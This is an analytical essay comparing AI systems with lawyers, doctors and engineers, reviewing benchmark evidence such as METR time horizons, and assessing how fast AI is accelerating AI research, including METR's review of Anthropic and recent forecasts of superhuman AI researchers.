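In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, and this became the standard evidence that AI had reached a lawyer's level. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) accepted that GPT-4 had passed but questioned the ranking. OpenAI's figure compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, so they scored lower than candidates in general. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank against more suitable groups.

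| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, many of them repeating | about 90th | |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the relevant comparison for expert level, because only people who pass the exam become lawyers. Compared with them, GPT-4 was average overall and near the bottom on essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's writing. Today's models would do far better, but every percentile a company publishes still depends on the comparison group.

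Direct comparisons with practising lawyers started to appear in 2025. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave legal AI tools and a group of lawyers the same tasks. In the February 2025 report, the best tools beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents, summarising them and extracting data. The lawyers were better at marking up changes to a contract and researching company filings. In October 2025 Vals AI tested AI products and lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers could use their usual sources but not generative AI.

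These results fit with GDPval and, like it, cover separate pieces of work with clear instructions. Models do much worse on longer tasks. For example, they scored zero in law on SemiAnalysis's GDPx test. In OpenAI's announcement, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, praised Astra for separating drafts from settled documents and pointing out unsupported assumptions. This is weak evidence because Harvey builds on the product it is describing, but it suggests which of lawyers' habits models are picking up.

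The best-known evidence from real practice is of failures. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of similar cases from courts around the world, which held several hundred by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over the same period, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. Each case also involved a human error as well as the model's, since a person signed the document without checking it.

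An average can conceal errors such as invented citations. If a model invents one citation in a hundred, its accuracy is 99%. But a brief with 30 citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case, and one is enough for a judge to impose a fine.

### Medicine

Language models have been able to achieve passing scores on questions from the US medical licensing exam since about 2023, so researchers have moved on to diagnosis. The most widely reported result is in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, from the summer of 2025, which describes a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Licensing exams put all the facts of a case in the question, but here the system started with a short description of the patient and had to decide what to ask and which medical tests to order. Microsoft assigned each medical test a price so it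 could measure cost as well as accuracy.

Microsoft's system, the Diagnostic Orchestrator, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors with different approaches who discuss the case before each step. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. Reports such as *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) presented this as four times the accuracy of doctors.

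The test conditions explain much of the gap. According to TechRound, the doctors had between 5 and 20 years of experience, but they worked without colleagues, books or AI tools, while the software could consult a simulated panel. The doctors were also generalists, and the journal publishes these cases because they are rare or confusing. A family doctor would refer such a patient to a specialist, which the test did not account for.

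The cases also left out the most common task in general practice, recognising the many patients who have nothing serious. A system that is good at finding rare diseases could do very well on these 304 cases and still order far too many tests in an ordinary clinic. The tested system spent about 20% less on tests than the doctors at a setting that got 80% of cases right, but more than the doctors at the setting that got 85.5% right.

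The journal's cases are public, so the models might have seen the answers in training, but this turns out to be a minor worry. The team held back the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them.

A model that identifies conditions well from written cases can do much worse when people consult it, as a 2025 study led by Andrew Bean at Oxford showed. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants left out important details, and they didn't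 always pick up the right suggestion when a model made it.

Newer models ask better questions than the models in the Oxford study did, and the study's participants were only pretending to be ill. The gap of 60 percentage points is still a warning, because part of a doctor's work is getting the facts from the patient, and an exam question supplies them.

The largest trial with real patients tested AI as an assistant to clinicians. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients of clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to report still feeling unwell, but the difference could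 have been due to chance.

The Nairobi trial is strong evidence that a model can catch errors a clinician misses. It doesn't show what would happen if the model saw the patients alone, which a copy of the model would have to do to count as an additional doctor. Recent progress on clinical questions has also been slow. On HealthBench Professional, a test of such questions, OpenAI reported 63.4% for Astra, compared with 60.5% for its previous model.

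### Engineering and the time horizon

Software engineering has the best evidence of any profession, because a program can check whether code works. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model takes. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

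METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task.
2. An agent attempts each of the tasks, more than a hundred in all, six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task took a person.
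4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The figures have grown very quickly. The table's figures for GPT-4 to GPT-5 and for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
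| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The last two rows are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

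Succeeding half the time is a low standard for professional work, and at 80% reliability the horizon is much shorter. Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly five hours at 50% reliability but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview.

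The two figures together give a rough idea of what happens at higher reliability. METR's curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes, and the curve reaches 80% at 27 minutes only if *b* is about 0.58. It then reaches 95% at about two minutes. For Mythos Preview, taking *h* as exactly 16 hours gives *b* = 1 and a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high reliability, because it would need many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result, so these are orders of magnitude at best.

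Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). If that continued, an 80% horizon of four hours would reach a 40-hour working week in about fourteen months and a 2,000-hour working year in a little over three years. Many of the short forecasts for AI that does a whole job rely on extrapolations like this, which assume that METR's tasks resemble the job.

METR says that its tasks don't closely match an expert's work. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people it times have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

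Companies have begun to publish how well AI agents do their own engineers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers also have to supervise agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

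Naam compared these data with the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. In the data, agents with 80% reliability could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

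Part of that gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than experts in the field. By Naam's account, researchers already thought such an expert might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave only a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. On this reading, METR's trend is a fair measure of progress, but estimating what a model can do for an experienced engineer would mean dividing its time horizon by ten to forty.

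Models can complete much longer tasks when the specification is exact. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, from 2026, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original and compare outputs, so it can always check whether its version is right. Few engineers have such a complete working example of what they are supposed to build. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI guessed would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks, far longer than the same model's 12-hour horizon.

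The results reversed on Epoch AI's own work, where no model met the standard for an employee. The failures included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Models still seem to lack judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a sceptic who sees AI as a normal technology, was not surprised that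 models still struggle with open-ended tasks.

Outside software the evidence is thinner. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI reported 95.9% for Astra, up from 83.3% for its previous model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic calling Fable 5.2's results on designing hardware devices promising, and saying the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for robots. Drawing a part is a small piece of a mechanical engineer's job. The engineer also has to find out what loads the part will carry, agree a tolerance the factory can meet, and take responsibility if the part breaks. No exam tests these things, and a practice trial of a bridge design would take years.

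### Twenty steps at 95%

Professional jobs take many steps, and small error rates compound across them. Suppose an agent prepares a contract in 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Success at each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

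To finish the whole contract correctly 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.74% of the time. This is one reason a model can do brilliantly on exam questions, each of which is a single step, and still fail most long tasks. It also means progress can look sudden, because going from 95% to 99% accuracy per step would barely raise an exam score but would more than double the share of contracts the agent completes.

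The calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. People finish long jobs mostly because they notice their mistakes and fix them. If a check after each step caught four out of five errors and the agent fixed them, the effective success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and the agent would get the contract right 82% of the time.

The 36% figure also assumes that errors are random, but real failures cluster in particular tasks. METR examined how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours performed on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model's 5% error rate per step came entirely from one contract in twenty that it could never do, it would finish 95% of contracts. The real figure will be between 36% and 95%, and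 finding it requires testing the model on whole contracts.

If a model has a 36% chance of being right on each attempt, five independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one is right, but running extra copies helps only if somebody can pick out the correct result.

### Signs of a false match

**Test questions that the model has already seen.** A model may have met the test, or something close to it, in its training data. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Earlier models had scored well on flaws that were already public, so OpenAI worried that models had seen them in training and built a second version from flaws reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, which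 could explain part of the drop. Someone judging a claim should look for a score on questions written after the model's training ended.

Published scores can also come from a version of a model that isn't for sale. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several numbers after announcing Astra, including Sol's result on the newer flaws, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher number came from a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell, and considered changing the number back.

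The doctors Microsoft compared with its AI had no books or colleagues to consult. METR generally avoids this mistake by giving its contractors the same instructions and tools as the agents. A fair test of expert level would go further and let the professionals work as they do on an ordinary day, with a search engine, a library and colleagues. For a firm choosing between a lawyer and an agent, the relevant comparison today is with a lawyer who uses AI, who is harder to beat than either a lawyer or an agent alone.

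**Tasks without clients or context.** In GDPval and in METR's tasks, someone has already turned a vague problem into a clear instruction. A prompt that a stranger could follow is a sign of this. Most professional work starts with a client who wants the wrong thing, or a file that is missing the important document. A model that has passed only clearly specified tasks may still be useful to a professional, but it can't replace one. Even a model that can handle unclear requests and incomplete files may take years to spread through a profession, for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

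**Average accuracy can hide rare, grave errors.** Suppose a doctor and a model each recommend drugs for 1,000 patients. The doctor gets 920 right and makes 80 harmless mistakes. The model gets 970 right and makes 25 harmless mistakes and five that could kill. The model is more accurate by five percentage points, but no hospital should use it unsupervised because of those five mistakes.

Small tests can't rule out errors like these. If an error never occurs in *n* cases, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that made no dangerous mistake on any of GDPval's 220 published tasks could still make one as often as once in 73 tasks. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous mistake, and a professional would have to check each case.

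## How fast AI improves when it does AI research

Expert-level AI matters more in AI research than in any other profession, because it can improve AI's abilities in all the others. If a model matches a good AI researcher, its owner can run thousands of copies to work on the methods that developers use to train every later model. Those models may be better at law, medicine and engineering, and also at AI research, so they can help improve the models that follow. I. J. Good described this loop, now called recursive self-improvement, in 1965.

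The loop can also shorten the gap in professions that AI masters later. Suppose AI matches AI researchers in 2028 and can do the thinking part of a surgeon's job in 2030. By then the copies will have spent two years speeding up AI research, so AI could go from matching a good surgeon's thinking to far surpassing it much faster than at today's pace.

AI research may well be among the first professions in which AI reaches expert level. Much of the work is writing and fixing code, which is what models do best, and a developer can often test an idea by training a small model and checking its scores. Some economic models predict an intelligence explosion if AI automates the research, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Whether that happens depends largely on how quickly the research gets harder.

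### The feedback model

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. AI copies that do research counteract this by adding to the workforce. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, and cumulative effort is all the research done on the problem so far.

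Suppose AI does all the research, and research speed rises in step with efficiency because better software lets the same chips run more copies. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
3. Research now runs twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
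4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% more time than the last, so progress slows down.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. The first doubling in the table takes four months, on the assumption that expert-level copies roughly double that pace at the start.

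| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 13 months | about a year and a half |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3 years 4 months | about 18 years |

If r were 1.5, ten doublings would be over long before a new solicitor had qualified, but if r were 0.7, a surgeon could finish training before the tenth. Nobody knows how many doublings separate expert level from superintelligence, so the table can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it shows how much the speed of progress depends on r.

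If r stayed at 1.5, the model's rounds would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Developers would run out of improvements or hit a physical limit before then, so r must eventually fall. The model also assumes that research needs only more copies. If experiments have to wait for chips, research speed rises more slowly than efficiency, and r has to be well above 1 for progress to accelerate.

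Estimates of r come mostly from the history of particular kinds of software. An economist picks a task such as image recognition, measures how much the compute needed for a fixed score has fallen over the years, and compares that with the growth in cumulative research effort. If cumulative effort doubled three times while efficiency doubled four times, r was about 1.3. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and found higher values for some other software. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2.

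That range runs from a loop that fades quickly to one that explodes, and it rests on limited data. Counts of researchers leave out the growth in computing for experiments, which probably accounts for some of the past progress. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical figures suggest. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to language models. AI companies have the best data, because they know how many people worked on each problem and what they achieved.

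### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their closest look at such data. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for the 11 weeks.

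METR saw scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, staff surveys and counts of code. It also interviewed about 15 people. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

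METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That argument was still possible based on the public models alone.

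The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

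Most of the METR team concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

It is harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

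Progress has sped up this much before without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began training reasoning models and using more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore almost double the pace on its own. METR had seen internal evidence when it credited AI with most of the latest rise, but readers can't use the index to check that judgement.

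METR also found that AI was mostly assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training. The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true, so a doubled pace is only weak evidence about r.

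### What Anthropic left out, and what METR doubts

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its conclusions and to tell readers which ones depended on missing evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

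McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, adding to the risks that METR worries about. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion told readers that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

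The redactions matter more for the 80% figure than for the benchmark result, which METR could publish with its interval and alternative analyses. Someone who thinks hiring explains more of the speed-up than METR does cannot test that idea.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation would speed up progress, and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects. It could be too high because the index favours tasks that a program can check, Anthropic made progress for reasons other than AI, and its progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

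METR's measurement alone doesn't show that superintelligence could arrive faster than a surgeon can be trained. If the step from expert level to superintelligence would take 20 years at the old pace, it would take ten at a constant doubled pace. That is shorter than a surgeon's 13 years of training but longer than an engineer's eight. For the step to take one or two years, the pace would have to keep rising, and one year of data can't establish that it will.

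### The companies' own measurements

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of less than two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

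In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research that AI leads, which Patel reports rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Extrapolating from these figures, Benjamin Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His projection assumes the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. But companies usually automate the easiest tasks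 first, and a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of the progress.

Staff give much higher figures when asked about their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People voted by clicking on emoji, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because answering took little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

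METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing of the questions could sway the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Controlled trials would be better, but METR's own trial of software developers had stopped giving a reliable estimate by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Such trials need people who will do some of their work without AI, and those people are getting harder to find.

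Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe, at least for a researcher's whole job.

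OpenAI publishes figures on how much its researchers use coding agents and how often the agents succeed. Between the start of summer and the end of August 2026, the tenth of its researchers who used agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day each to more than $7,000, according to Patel. OpenAI wouldn't spend that much on something useless, but a researcher can run seven times as many agents without learning seven times as much. The company's estimate that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours is more informative, because it measures results. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

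### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has worked out what that could imply for research. Others at METR disagree with his result, but his reasoning is useful because it shows why an eightfold increase in code could speed up research by much less.

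Code is only one part of a researcher's job. The rest is thinking, reading results, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, total research output is

code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where *a* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it and AI helped with nothing else, output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding took 30% of the time, the same eightfold rise in code would give only 1.9.

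Kwa tried other assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of ideas, and the answer stayed close to 2.8. The eightfold rise in code rules out the most pessimistic assumption, that code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. If that were true, researchers who could code instantly would spend all their time on the other half of the job, get through twice as much of it, and so need only twice as much code.

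AI progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that overall speed rises roughly with researcher speed to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, if eight times as much code, with every line as useful as before, makes researchers 2.8 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast.

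Each line of code is probably less useful than before. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.8 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up to about 2.1. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a small convenience tool. One of Kwa's colleagues guessed that, after allowing for both effects, the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold. That would make researchers about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

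On Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold rise in code is compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to nearly a doubling. Kwa still thinks researchers at Anthropic were probably more than twice as fast, with a reasonable central estimate of about 2.5 times. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which may be wrong if writing code with AI is more fun than thinking about results. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

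### Forecasts that AI will do the research by itself

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

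In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will also be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That is close to the usual definition of superintelligence, though a system could beat every individual expert and still lose to a large team.

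Lifland and colleagues started from the figure that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That speedup put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then projected forward in several ways.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
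| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, if software alone can sustain the acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| The project's own model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

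The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the rows use data from one company and the project revised all of them in response to the same METR report. Three of the first four methods also leave out the effect of automation on the pace, so their dates would be too late if the loop works. The date based on staff reports could be too early, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them.

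The last row deserves particular caution. Before November, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by that month. A model whose forecast was so far off may have the wrong structure, and selecting the few runs that happened to match doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

Dates like these are also sensitive to small changes in the early data. When the team added an estimate that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, their model's date moved later. The same low estimate has the opposite effect on a projection that extends the extra speed (the speed-up minus one), as the project did for coding in August. With that estimate, the extra speed rose 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, and another such rise would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as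 without AI by next May. If the true speed-up last May was 1.4-fold, the same method gives only about 2.2. Nobody measured the May figure well enough to choose between 1.2 and 1.4.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme outcomes in a few years rather than a few months.

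### Whether mathematics is a preview

Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, because of how quickly it has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. They did this while showing little sign of being able to ask deep new questions.

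Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a proof of an obscure conjecture mainly for the theory it leads to. AI companies want training methods that work, and deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. A system that can only work through well-defined problems would therefore be worth more to Anthropic or OpenAI than to a mathematics department.

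AI may also improve faster by finding ideas that people have overlooked. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from a 2017 paper, but many researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a way for the model to connect distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Today's models are good at combining known ideas from neighbouring fields and persistently trying them out, so if useful combinations go unnoticed for years, models may find many of them.

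That example looks easier in hindsight than it was. A researcher in 2015 had hundreds of ideas that looked about as promising as the transformer, and most of them would have failed. Mathematicians can also discard a bad proof with almost no effort because a computer checks it, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for problems where an experiment that needs little compute gives a reliable result, such as making a known training method run faster.

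Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has worked on the Olmo models, argues instead that AI will greatly speed up engineering without fundamentally changing how AI research advances. He expects researchers to write code, run tests and fix crashed training runs much faster, but he thinks progress will still come from people who decide what is worth trying, and that each improvement will still take more resources than the last.

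By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how fast research as a whole can go. If engineering is 60% of AI research and choosing and interpreting experiments is the other 40%, making the engineering ten times as fast makes research about 2.2 times as fast. A hundredfold gain in engineering brings research close to 2.5 times its original pace, the most that faster engineering alone can achieve. Under these assumptions, Lambert would expect a doubled pace like the one METR found at a company whose engineers have very good tools, and Patel would expect it as an early stage of a loop in which AI goes on to take over the other 40%.

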